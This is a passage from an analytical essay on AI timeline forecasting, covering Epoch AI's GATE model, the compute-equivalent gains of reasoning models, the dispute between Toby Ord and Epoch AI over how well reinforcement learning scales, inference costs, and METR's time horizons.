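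Other assumptions push the date later. In GATE, algorithms initially improve by 70% a year, because Epoch AI expects slower progress across the whole range of human work than on particular benchmarks. Their total improvement after 2025 is capped at a factor of 10,000. Even with the maximum improvement throughout, a training run of 1e34 effective FLOP would take at least 1e30 physical operations. At GATE's 2025 prices, that would require about a trillion dollars' worth of chips running at full speed for a year. Separate research cited by Erdil and colleagues finds that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training in the range of 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP, which includes a run of this size.

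These assumptions partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Growth of 12-fold a year from 5e25 FLOP would reach 1e34 FLOP in late 2032, somewhat earlier than GATE does with a hundred times the actual spending. The 2034 date is therefore weak support for a requirement of 3e36 FLOP, even though it looks moderate compared with other forecasts. According to Epoch AI's (2026) review of its work in 2025, the remaining work on GATE included calibrating it with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters to give realistic predictions.

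## Epoch AI's conversion of reasoning into training compute

GATE has a setting for longer thinking, but its value comes from 2023 estimates that predate reasoning models. In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg, also at Epoch AI, used the scores of real reasoning models instead. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to do as well as o1. Researchers call this factor a compute-equivalent gain. Because it is in the same units as a training requirement, a forecaster can put it straight into a model, but can also easily count it twice.

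### From a score to an amount of compute

Within one family of ordinary models, those with more pre-training generally score higher on a benchmark. Ho and Berg plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. On that curve they found the amount of compute at which an ordinary model would reach the reasoning model's score. The last step is a division:

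compute-equivalent gain = compute on the curve at the reasoning model's score / pre-training compute of the ordinary model it came from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models score 25% on a test after 1e24 FLOP of pre-training, 50% after 1e25 and 75% after 1e26. If reasoning training raises the middle model's score to 75%, it matches an ordinary model trained with 1e26 FLOP, a tenfold compute gain. If it had scored 90%, the same S-shaped curve would give 1e27 FLOP, a hundredfold gain. Near the top of the scale, those 15 extra percentage points multiply the estimated gain by ten, which makes the method unreliable on tests that models have nearly solved.

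o1 at its highest thinking setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at a medium setting and o3, and also used two sets of competition mathematics problems. The gains were again on the order of ten.

Anthropic's Claude was the only other model family for which Epoch AI could attempt an estimate. It had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute figures for Gemini. For Claude, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The estimated gains ranged from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to a factor of 100, with a central figure of around 10.

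### Half from training, half from thinking

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which makes it possible to roughly separate the gain from training from the gain from extended thinking. With thinking off, the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet should come from training alone. Ho and Berg found that this was about half of the total improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. A total gain of 10 is then a factor of about 3.2 from reasoning training multiplied by another 3.2 from extended thinking. Toby Ord later used this split in a broader argument about the sources of recent gains.

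The split also implies an exchange rate for chain of thought, a technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure in 2023. Extended thinking multiplied Claude's output by 10 to 20, or 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, and had the same effect as half an order of magnitude of pre-training. At that rate, replacing a full order of magnitude of training would take 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude of thinking, which is much worse than the 1.2 Jones measured in Hex. The rate is close to GATE's default of 2, but the gains vary from 1 to 100, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

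The two halves are also hard to separate. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the "training" half comes from longer output. Larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains, so the split varies with the budget. The thinking half probably depends on the training half, since GPT-4o gained little from taking the most common of 64 answers.

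### Uncertain pairs and checkable answers

Ho and Berg call several parts of their own method suspicious, including the pairing of models. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case some of o3's apparent gain comes from a better starting model.

Another problem has the opposite effect, making the estimate of the gain too low. The later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, but the curve represents the whole improvement as an effect of compute. This makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so o1's score matches a smaller increase in compute on the curve than it should.

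Ho and Berg point out that for very large gains, developers would not have enough data to train the ordinary model in the comparison. The factor then describes an equivalent training run that nobody could carry out. ARC Prize raised a similar but stronger doubt, about whether any amount of compute would have been enough for GPT-4.

The benchmarks probably favour reasoning models, because most have short answers that a computer can check, and developers can train directly on such problems. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had paired results showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. But easy checking doesn't fully explain the gains, since several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended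 answers, even though OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute.

An exception of one tenth matters a lot when estimating the compute needed for full automation, because an AI has to manage the hardest remaining task before it can do all of the work. The average gain over benchmarks is a poor guide to the gain on that task. If reasoning gives a tenfold gain on nine tenths of research tasks and none on the rest, partial automation comes earlier, but full automation needs as much compute as before. The remaining tasks might still become easier in some other way, for instance if AI help with everything else lets people reorganise the work around them.

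### What a tenfold gain is worth to a forecaster

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress. The forecast date moves by less because physical compute is also growing. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by about eleven months. Across the Claude range, the shift would be between zero and almost two years.

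A forecaster can add this gain to the usual trend only if the trend excludes reasoning training. The threefold figure does exclude it, because it comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues that covers only pre-training. By 2026 Ho preferred a higher figure, guessing in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, a newsletter for more informal analysis, that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That rate already includes the gain from o1, so adding the gain to it would count it twice.

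A forecast can account for a discovery by changing the compute requirement, the current level of effective compute or the growth rate. In a hypothetical forecast from the end of 2024, the requirement is 1e32 FLOP in base-year terms and an ordinary model is at 1e27. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the product of fourfold growth in physical compute and a threefold gain from algorithms.

| How the forecaster treats the tenfold gain | Forecast date |
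|---|---|
| As part of ordinary progress | August 2029 |
| Adds it to current effective compute | September 2028 |
| Lowers the requirement instead | September 2028 |
| Does both | October 2027 |
| Raises algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, and nothing else | February 2028 |
| Does all three | November 2026 |

The October 2027 date comes from counting one discovery twice. Raising the growth rate is justified if progress has sped up, but a rate measured across 2024 already includes the jump that came with o1. Using the gain in all three places makes the date nearly three years earlier.

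The same kind of error can occur between algorithms and hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A laboratory runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, then buys more and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers later restore the speed to 60%. The laboratory may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but an outside forecaster who assumed the new chips would run at the usual 60% has already counted it.

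The gains from better algorithms may themselves depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16, and extending the trend to 1e23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. The experiments stopped at 1e18, so the last figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

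If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms comes from using old algorithms in larger training runs. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to slow should then expect algorithmic progress to slow too. The tenfold gain from reasoning may also depend on scale. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. No one knows whether a factor measured near GPT-4o's scale still holds at a scale a million times larger, where many of the published requirements lie.

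### One step or a faster trend

Ho and Berg's method compares pairs of models, so it cannot show whether reasoning gave a single boost or made all later progress faster. A measure that covers several years, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can show this. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, so Epoch AI can compare models too far apart in ability for any single test to separate them. The scores are a bit like IQ points. As Epoch AI explains, a score means nothing alone, but in theory a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

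Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. These are some of the record scores beside the trend line for reasoning models, which Epoch AI fitted to releases up to June 2026:

| Model | Release | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
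| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 154 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The trend line for reasoning models starts higher than the non-reasoning line and rises faster. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, it was almost five points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster rise soon matters more than this initial gap. Extending the old line to mid-November 2026 puts it about 21 points below the new one, and the initial gap accounts for less than a quarter of that difference.

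The step also gives a rough check on the tenfold estimate. If effective compute was growing 12-fold a year before reasoning models, the index rose about six points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A step of almost five points then corresponds to about a sixfold increase, which is fairly close to tenfold for such a different method.

Under the same conversion, the faster trend of fourteen points a year would mean that effective compute grows more than 200-fold a year. If physical training compute still grew fourfold, algorithms would have to become about sixty times as efficient every year, just above the top of Ho's range. More likely, some of the faster progress comes from longer thinking and from rapidly growing reinforcement learning, which a conversion based on older models does not separate out.

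The evidence that progress sped up comes from more than one index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to early data and tests how well each predicts the results of later models. On three measures (the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizons), the best predictor was two straight lines with a jump between them, the second two to three times as steep as the first. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the growth rate is uncertain.

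The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically.

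Even the timing of the acceleration is not quite settled. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Taken literally, that date means reasoning models did not start the acceleration. However, the date may be too early because the fitted line could bend but not jump, so it would have to bend before a jump to reach the higher scores after it. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning and thinking time within the same few months, so "reasoning models" refers to several changes at once.

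The newest scores, taken at face value, would suggest a further speed-up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the older trend, the 90% range for a record model at that time was roughly 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is only one data point.

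A difference of a few points may also mean little. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee first broke it down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. The new method is sensitive to how perfect scores are treated, according to the title of Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, and this presumably matters most for the strongest models.

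Models with high scores are also still some way from being able to replace staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The faster trend is good evidence that effective compute has been growing faster than the old forecasts assumed, but much weaker evidence about how many points or FLOP remain before full automation of research.

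### Does thinking time count as algorithmic progress?

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress in terms of training compute alone, so the whole gain from reasoning models counts, including the half that comes from longer reasoning. This makes some sense, since the Transformer was also a new kind of model and researchers count its advantages as algorithmic progress.

The objection is that training compute was only a proxy for cost, and a good one only while models answered immediately. A model that needs a tenth as much training compute but does fifteen times as much reasoning counts as tenfold progress, even if it uses more compute in total, as in the earlier example of a billion research tasks.

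This makes some very high estimates hard to interpret. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measures how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across ability levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

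These figures are far above the threefold rate for pre-training, partly because they include post-training. Later models in the comparison are also more likely to be reasoning models, and the calculation does not count the extra compute they use to reason. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from shifting compute from training to inference. Scher's numbers are still appropriate for estimating how soon a small developer can match what a large one does today, at least for a demonstration.

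In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes would leave long reasoning out of the efficiency figures and group it with changes such as the ability to handle images, which are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Apart from the Transformer, Byrnes credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models. A forecaster who gives reasoning no multiplier must also still explain why models improved so much with so little extra training.

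Price data offer some support for counting the compute used in reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiles about 21,000 posted prices for AI models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute because they include profit margins, but this pattern is what one would expect if buyers were paying for part of the improvement each time they used a model.

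Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* cautions that token use can rise because models are taking on larger tasks. A model doing a week-long job will use more tokens than one answering a question, just as a person would need more hours. The total cost rises, but not necessarily relative to what a person would charge for the same work. The post argues that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions such as the Mathematical Olympiad.

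For a compute forecast, the choice of definition matters less than using it consistently. Davidson's model and GATE already have a separate term for thinking time, so their users should credit only the training half of the gain to algorithms, a factor of about 3.2, or roughly one year of progress at a threefold gain per year. Cotra's formula has no such term, so the full factor of ten is the better value to use there, provided the forecaster also allows for each automated researcher writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

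## The dispute over reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The tenfold gain that Ho and Berg measured came from a stage of training that cost little compared with pre-training. Reasoning models would bring automated research much closer if developers could keep enlarging that stage cheaply, but the easy gains would end if it soon cost as much as pre-training. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how much further reasoning training could grow, and Toby Ord estimated how much that growth would improve AI. Ord concluded that advanced AI was probably further away than many people thought, and Epoch AI published a reply in February 2026.

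### How large reasoning training was in early 2025

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train o1 or o3, but at the launch of o3 it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute. On that chart, the finished o3 used ten times as much compute as the finished o1. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI in May 2025, judged that the chart almost certainly shows compute for reasoning training only. The first version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25%, which would make little sense if the axis included pre-training.

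The chart gives a ratio but no absolute figure, so he turned to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scores about as well as o1 and whose developer has disclosed far more. Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reasoning training took about 6e23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and had the model generate some 2 trillion tokens. That amount of compute is about 20% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.

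The true share may be smaller. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. It lists 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million for pre-training. If a chip-hour did the same amount of arithmetic in both stages, R1-Zero's reasoning training took only about 1.1e23 FLOP.

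The largest training runs of the time used more than 1e26 FLOP in total. If o1's reasoning training was about the size of R1's, it used some 170 times less compute than those runs (2.2 orders of magnitude). o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. If reasoning training continued to grow tenfold every four months and total training compute grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about eleven months. Starting from the lower figure would add less than four months.

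After that, compute for reasoning training could grow no faster than total training compute, so its growth would drop from a thousandfold a year to about fourfold. Josh You expected this to happen within about a year and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow down too. He also saw a risk that developers would run out of suitable hard problems first.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

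OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI was focused on scaling up the later stages of training. It did this on a smaller model because it faced pressure from competitors, and testing new training methods on a large model takes a lot of time and compute. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base model. If so, 18 months of improvement came from the later stages of training alone.

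Those comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Reasoning models may take more experiments to develop than ordinary ones.

Some developers reached the crossover about when Josh You expected or earlier. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting it used as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released its Composer 1.5 model in February 2026. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, and more compute after pre-training than had gone into pre-training the base model.

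By May 2026 the ratio was higher still. According to a Cursor graphic that Creeta cites in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, about 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into Cursor's own additional training, nearly six times as much as went into the open base model it started from. Some of that training was further pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning is lower.

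Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which also fits the forecast. A developer that already spends most of its compute on the later stages can no longer expand them much by shifting compute from elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep such figures confidential, so it is unclear when, or whether, they reached the same point.

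Progress has not slowed so far, judging by the record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Josh You had allowed for this, since better data and algorithms might have caused most of the early gains. Progress may also have continued because developers have started enlarging pre-training again, as SemiAnalysis reports OpenAI has.

### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against reasoning-training compute and the other against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100, and the points on each chart lie close to a straight line.

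A hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reasoning training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, treats the second line as half as steep as the first. For the same rise of 60 percentage points, this gives

thinking: 60 / 30 points per tenfold increase = 2 orders of magnitude, or 100 times as much

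reasoning training: 60 / 15 points per tenfold increase = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much.

The 10,000 figure is rounded. A rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which would put the figure at about 4,300. Ord also checks the chart from the o3 launch, where a 10,000-fold increase in reasoning training raises accuracy from about 26% to 88%. That slope gives about 7,400.

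If training is half as effective as thinking on this scale, ten times the training should improve results about as much as three times the thinking. o3 had ten times as much reasoning training as o1, and o1 does need about three times as many tokens to match it. Ord finds the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests, which would fit another tenfold increase in training. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much reasoning training GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't confirm the rate.

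Ord had already argued that reasoning training helps mostly by making longer thinking useful. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model at the same number of tokens and attributed 63% to 92% of the improvement on three tests to longer thinking. His figures are higher than Ho and Berg's estimate of half, partly because he also counts the extra text Claude writes with extended thinking switched off.

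### Why Ord expects slower progress

So far, developers have paid very little for the shallow slope. Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold at each step. At Ord's rate, every step helps as much as tripling the thinking time, but the cost per step rises steeply:

| Reasoning training compared with pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the previous step |
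|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times as large | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times as large | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased reasoning training about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training a model. The next millionfold increase would multiply that cost by nearly a million.

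Ord also compares reasoning training with pre-training, which grew about a hundredfold with each early GPT generation. He takes from earlier research that such an increase improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking. By his estimate, reasoning training would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement. To do this for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of its current one, and the training would use five years of the world's electricity.

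That calculation multiplies two uncertain rates. The million falls to about 60,000 at the rate Jones measured in Hex, which was 1.2 orders of magnitude of thinking for each order of magnitude of training. It rises to 100 million or more at the poorer rate implied by Ho and Berg's results for Claude. Even 60,000 is too much for developers to afford soon.

For these reasons, Ord thinks developers will increasingly have to rely on longer thinking, which costs more every time someone uses the model. He warns that AI may be "losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". Growth in compute has driven much of AI's progress, so unless a new method replaces it, he expects progress to slow and timelines to lengthen.

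This conclusion assumes that larger pre-training runs no longer help much. Ord wrote after GPT-4.5's results had disappointed many people, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that better pre-training also led to better results from reinforcement learning. The slope on OpenAI's charts may therefore be steeper for a stronger base model.

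### How reliable is the factor of 10,000?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that when a model can do a task by thinking for longer, this is often a more efficient use of compute than further reinforcement learning. But it calls the data behind the 10,000 figure thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few points, and outsiders don't know details that could change the slope.

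The complaint about the axes is the weakest of the three. Ord's revised paper includes a later version of the chart, on which OpenAI had labelled the relative amounts of compute. These labels confirm the hundredfold range. However, the slope still comes from a few data points for one company's models on a mathematics exam.

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that training methods have improved since o1. Its evidence is the study by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning on language models. They found that results follow an S-shaped curve:

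share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B).

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. That is about 10,000 times as much if B is 0.3, which is Ord's figure, and about 100 times as much if B is 0.6.

Epoch AI points out that the best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI has doubled its own slope since o1, further reasoning training is now about as effective as further thinking was on the original charts. Epoch AI thinks a large improvement is likely, because OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient while it used so little compute. However, Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI.

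The study also gives some support to Ord's pessimism, because the curve levels off for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found some changes that raised this ceiling, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised it from 52% to 61%. But many popular techniques only helped the model reach the same ceiling faster. Ord's straight line is presumably the middle of such a curve, so extending it another six orders of magnitude could be too optimistic.

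Nobody has tested predictions over a range nearly that wide. Khatri and colleagues fitted one curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, which is only a doubling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such predictions depends on the training problems and the subject of the test, even when predicting later stages of the same training run.

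*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a possible reason for the shallow slope. A model can learn from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

A constant disadvantage of this kind would shift the line to the right without changing its slope. The line would become shallower only if the disadvantage grew during training, which may happen because the attempts get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this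 would halve the slope.

If this is the explanation, developers can improve the slope by limiting the length of attempts or giving feedback before the end of an attempt. Cursor did the latter for Composer 2.5, whose attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the model made a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint.

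Comparing slopes also leaves out tasks that a model can do only after more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks many of METR's longer tasks are like this. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar case by training two small models on mathematics and giving them 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt than they had before training, but fewer within 1,024 attempts.

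A puzzle called BoxNet gave the opposite result. Before training, one of the models solved it 3.8% of the time with one attempt and 34% of the time with 1,024 attempts. Training raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. BoxNet may be the more relevant case, because automating research depends heavily on tasks at which current models almost always fail. However, it is only one puzzle, and the models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters.

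### What a fixed level of performance costs

Epoch AI's other main argument is that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini at a high thinking setting needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at a low setting with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

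A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. If a programming job cost $50,000 when an AI first became able to do it, it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

Several improvements contribute to the fall. Smaller models catch up with larger ones, software generates tokens more efficiently, chips get cheaper, and developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI expects some of these improvements to slow, since there may be a minimum size for a generally capable agent. Small models that learn by imitating large ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the measured trend may overstate the fall.

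Epoch AI measures what last year's performance costs now, while Ord is concerned with what the next improvement will cost, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to. If the best models need ten times as much thinking every year to keep improving, and the cost of a given amount of thinking falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, their cost per task stays the same or doubles. If they need 100 times as much thinking, it rises 10- to 20-fold. This calculation probably overstates the savings, because part of the measured fall in cost comes from models needing fewer tokens.

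The distinction also explains why Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. People who keep moving to the newest model don't get the full saving from last year's capabilities becoming cheaper.

### Reusing the reasoning

Developers can also save compute by training a new model on the long reasoning of an earlier one, as two of the reasoning models that Josh You examined show. Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The model then scored about as well as R1 and o1 with roughly 1e23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 1% of its pre-training compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, and it also scored well with under 1e20 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

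DeepSeek regularly trains models to reproduce the abilities of other models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how the company transferred reasoning ability from its R1 models to DeepSeek-V3 during a final stage that took only 5,000 chip-hours, presumably not counting the compute used to train R1. For DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different subjects, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities.

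This only partly weakens Ord's argument that thinking uses more compute every time a model is run. A model that copies long chains of reasoning still writes long chains, so the compute savings come mainly from using a smaller model and doing less reinforcement learning. Reducing the number of tokens takes a further step, such as training on only the shortest successful attempts.

It is less clear how much reuse would help to build the *first* automated researcher, because no earlier model will have produced successful solutions to the hardest research tasks. Developers could work up to those tasks through gradually harder ones, training each model on the previous model's successes. This works best where a computer can check the results, because otherwise developers may train on wrong results that look right.

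Reuse also makes training compute harder to count. Phi-4-reasoning's own reinforcement learning used at least 6,000 times less compute than the estimate for R1, but only because another company had already trained a model to produce the reasoning it learned from. The smaller figure applies to a developer that copies a published model, and would underestimate the compute needed to build the first automated researcher.

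### The training requirement and the cost of automated researchers

The dispute mainly affects forecasts of how quickly effective compute grows. If Ord is right, a model such as GATE, which counts both kinds of training equally, overstates the supply of effective compute. Neither Ord nor Epoch AI derives a new training requirement from the dispute.

Suppose a requirement is five orders of magnitude above current effective compute, physical training compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At Ord's rate, six orders of magnitude of reasoning training are worth two of pre-training. If all the additional compute goes into reasoning training, its fourfold annual growth is therefore worth only 1.6-fold growth in pre-training compute.

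| Value of the additional training compute | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to reach the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Same as pre-training | 12-fold | 4.6 |
| Ord's rate | 4.8-fold | 7.4 |
| Twice Ord's slope | 7.6-fold | 5.7 |

Ord's rate delays the date by almost three years, and doubling the slope removes more than half of that delay. Both estimates are probably too pessimistic, since developers seem to be enlarging pre-training again and can divide their compute between the two stages. However, developers may not sustain fourfold growth. Josh You told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that even fivefold growth a year would be ambitious.

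On the cost of running automated researchers, the two views differ mainly in how long a high price would last. If the first automated researcher costs ten times as much per hour as a person, and costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would match the cost of a person after 12 to 17 months. Starting at 100 times, this would take two to three years. Ord's argument makes the high starting price more likely, while Epoch AI's evidence suggests it would not last very long. During that period, a laboratory could still use a few automated researchers on its most valuable problems, including how to make automated researchers cheaper.

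Laboratories are already spending much more on running AI for research, even as each task gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. At that rate, use grows 4.6-fold in a little over two months, while the world's capacity to run AI agents had taken a year to grow that much. OpenAI can sustain such growth only for a while, by giving its researchers a larger share of its chips.

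## AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and the requirement for an automated coder

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how quickly effective compute will grow, but neither estimates how much an automated researcher needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its estimate on the length of tasks AI can complete rather than on the brain. Its members judge how long those tasks would have to be for AI to replace programmers, then estimate how much more effective compute AI would need to complete them.

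The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing how AI at one company could take over programming, then research, and become superintelligent during 2027. The group also published a forecasting model, which it replaced in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its posts mostly give the requirement for an automated coder as a task length, which the new model converts into effective compute.

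### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. To measure it, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research-engineering tasks, including RE-Bench and 66 new shorter tasks, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents.

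To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for four hours, and it isn't adjusted for the compute the AI uses. If a model succeeds because it thinks for longer, its horizon rises just as much as if it had succeeded because of better training.

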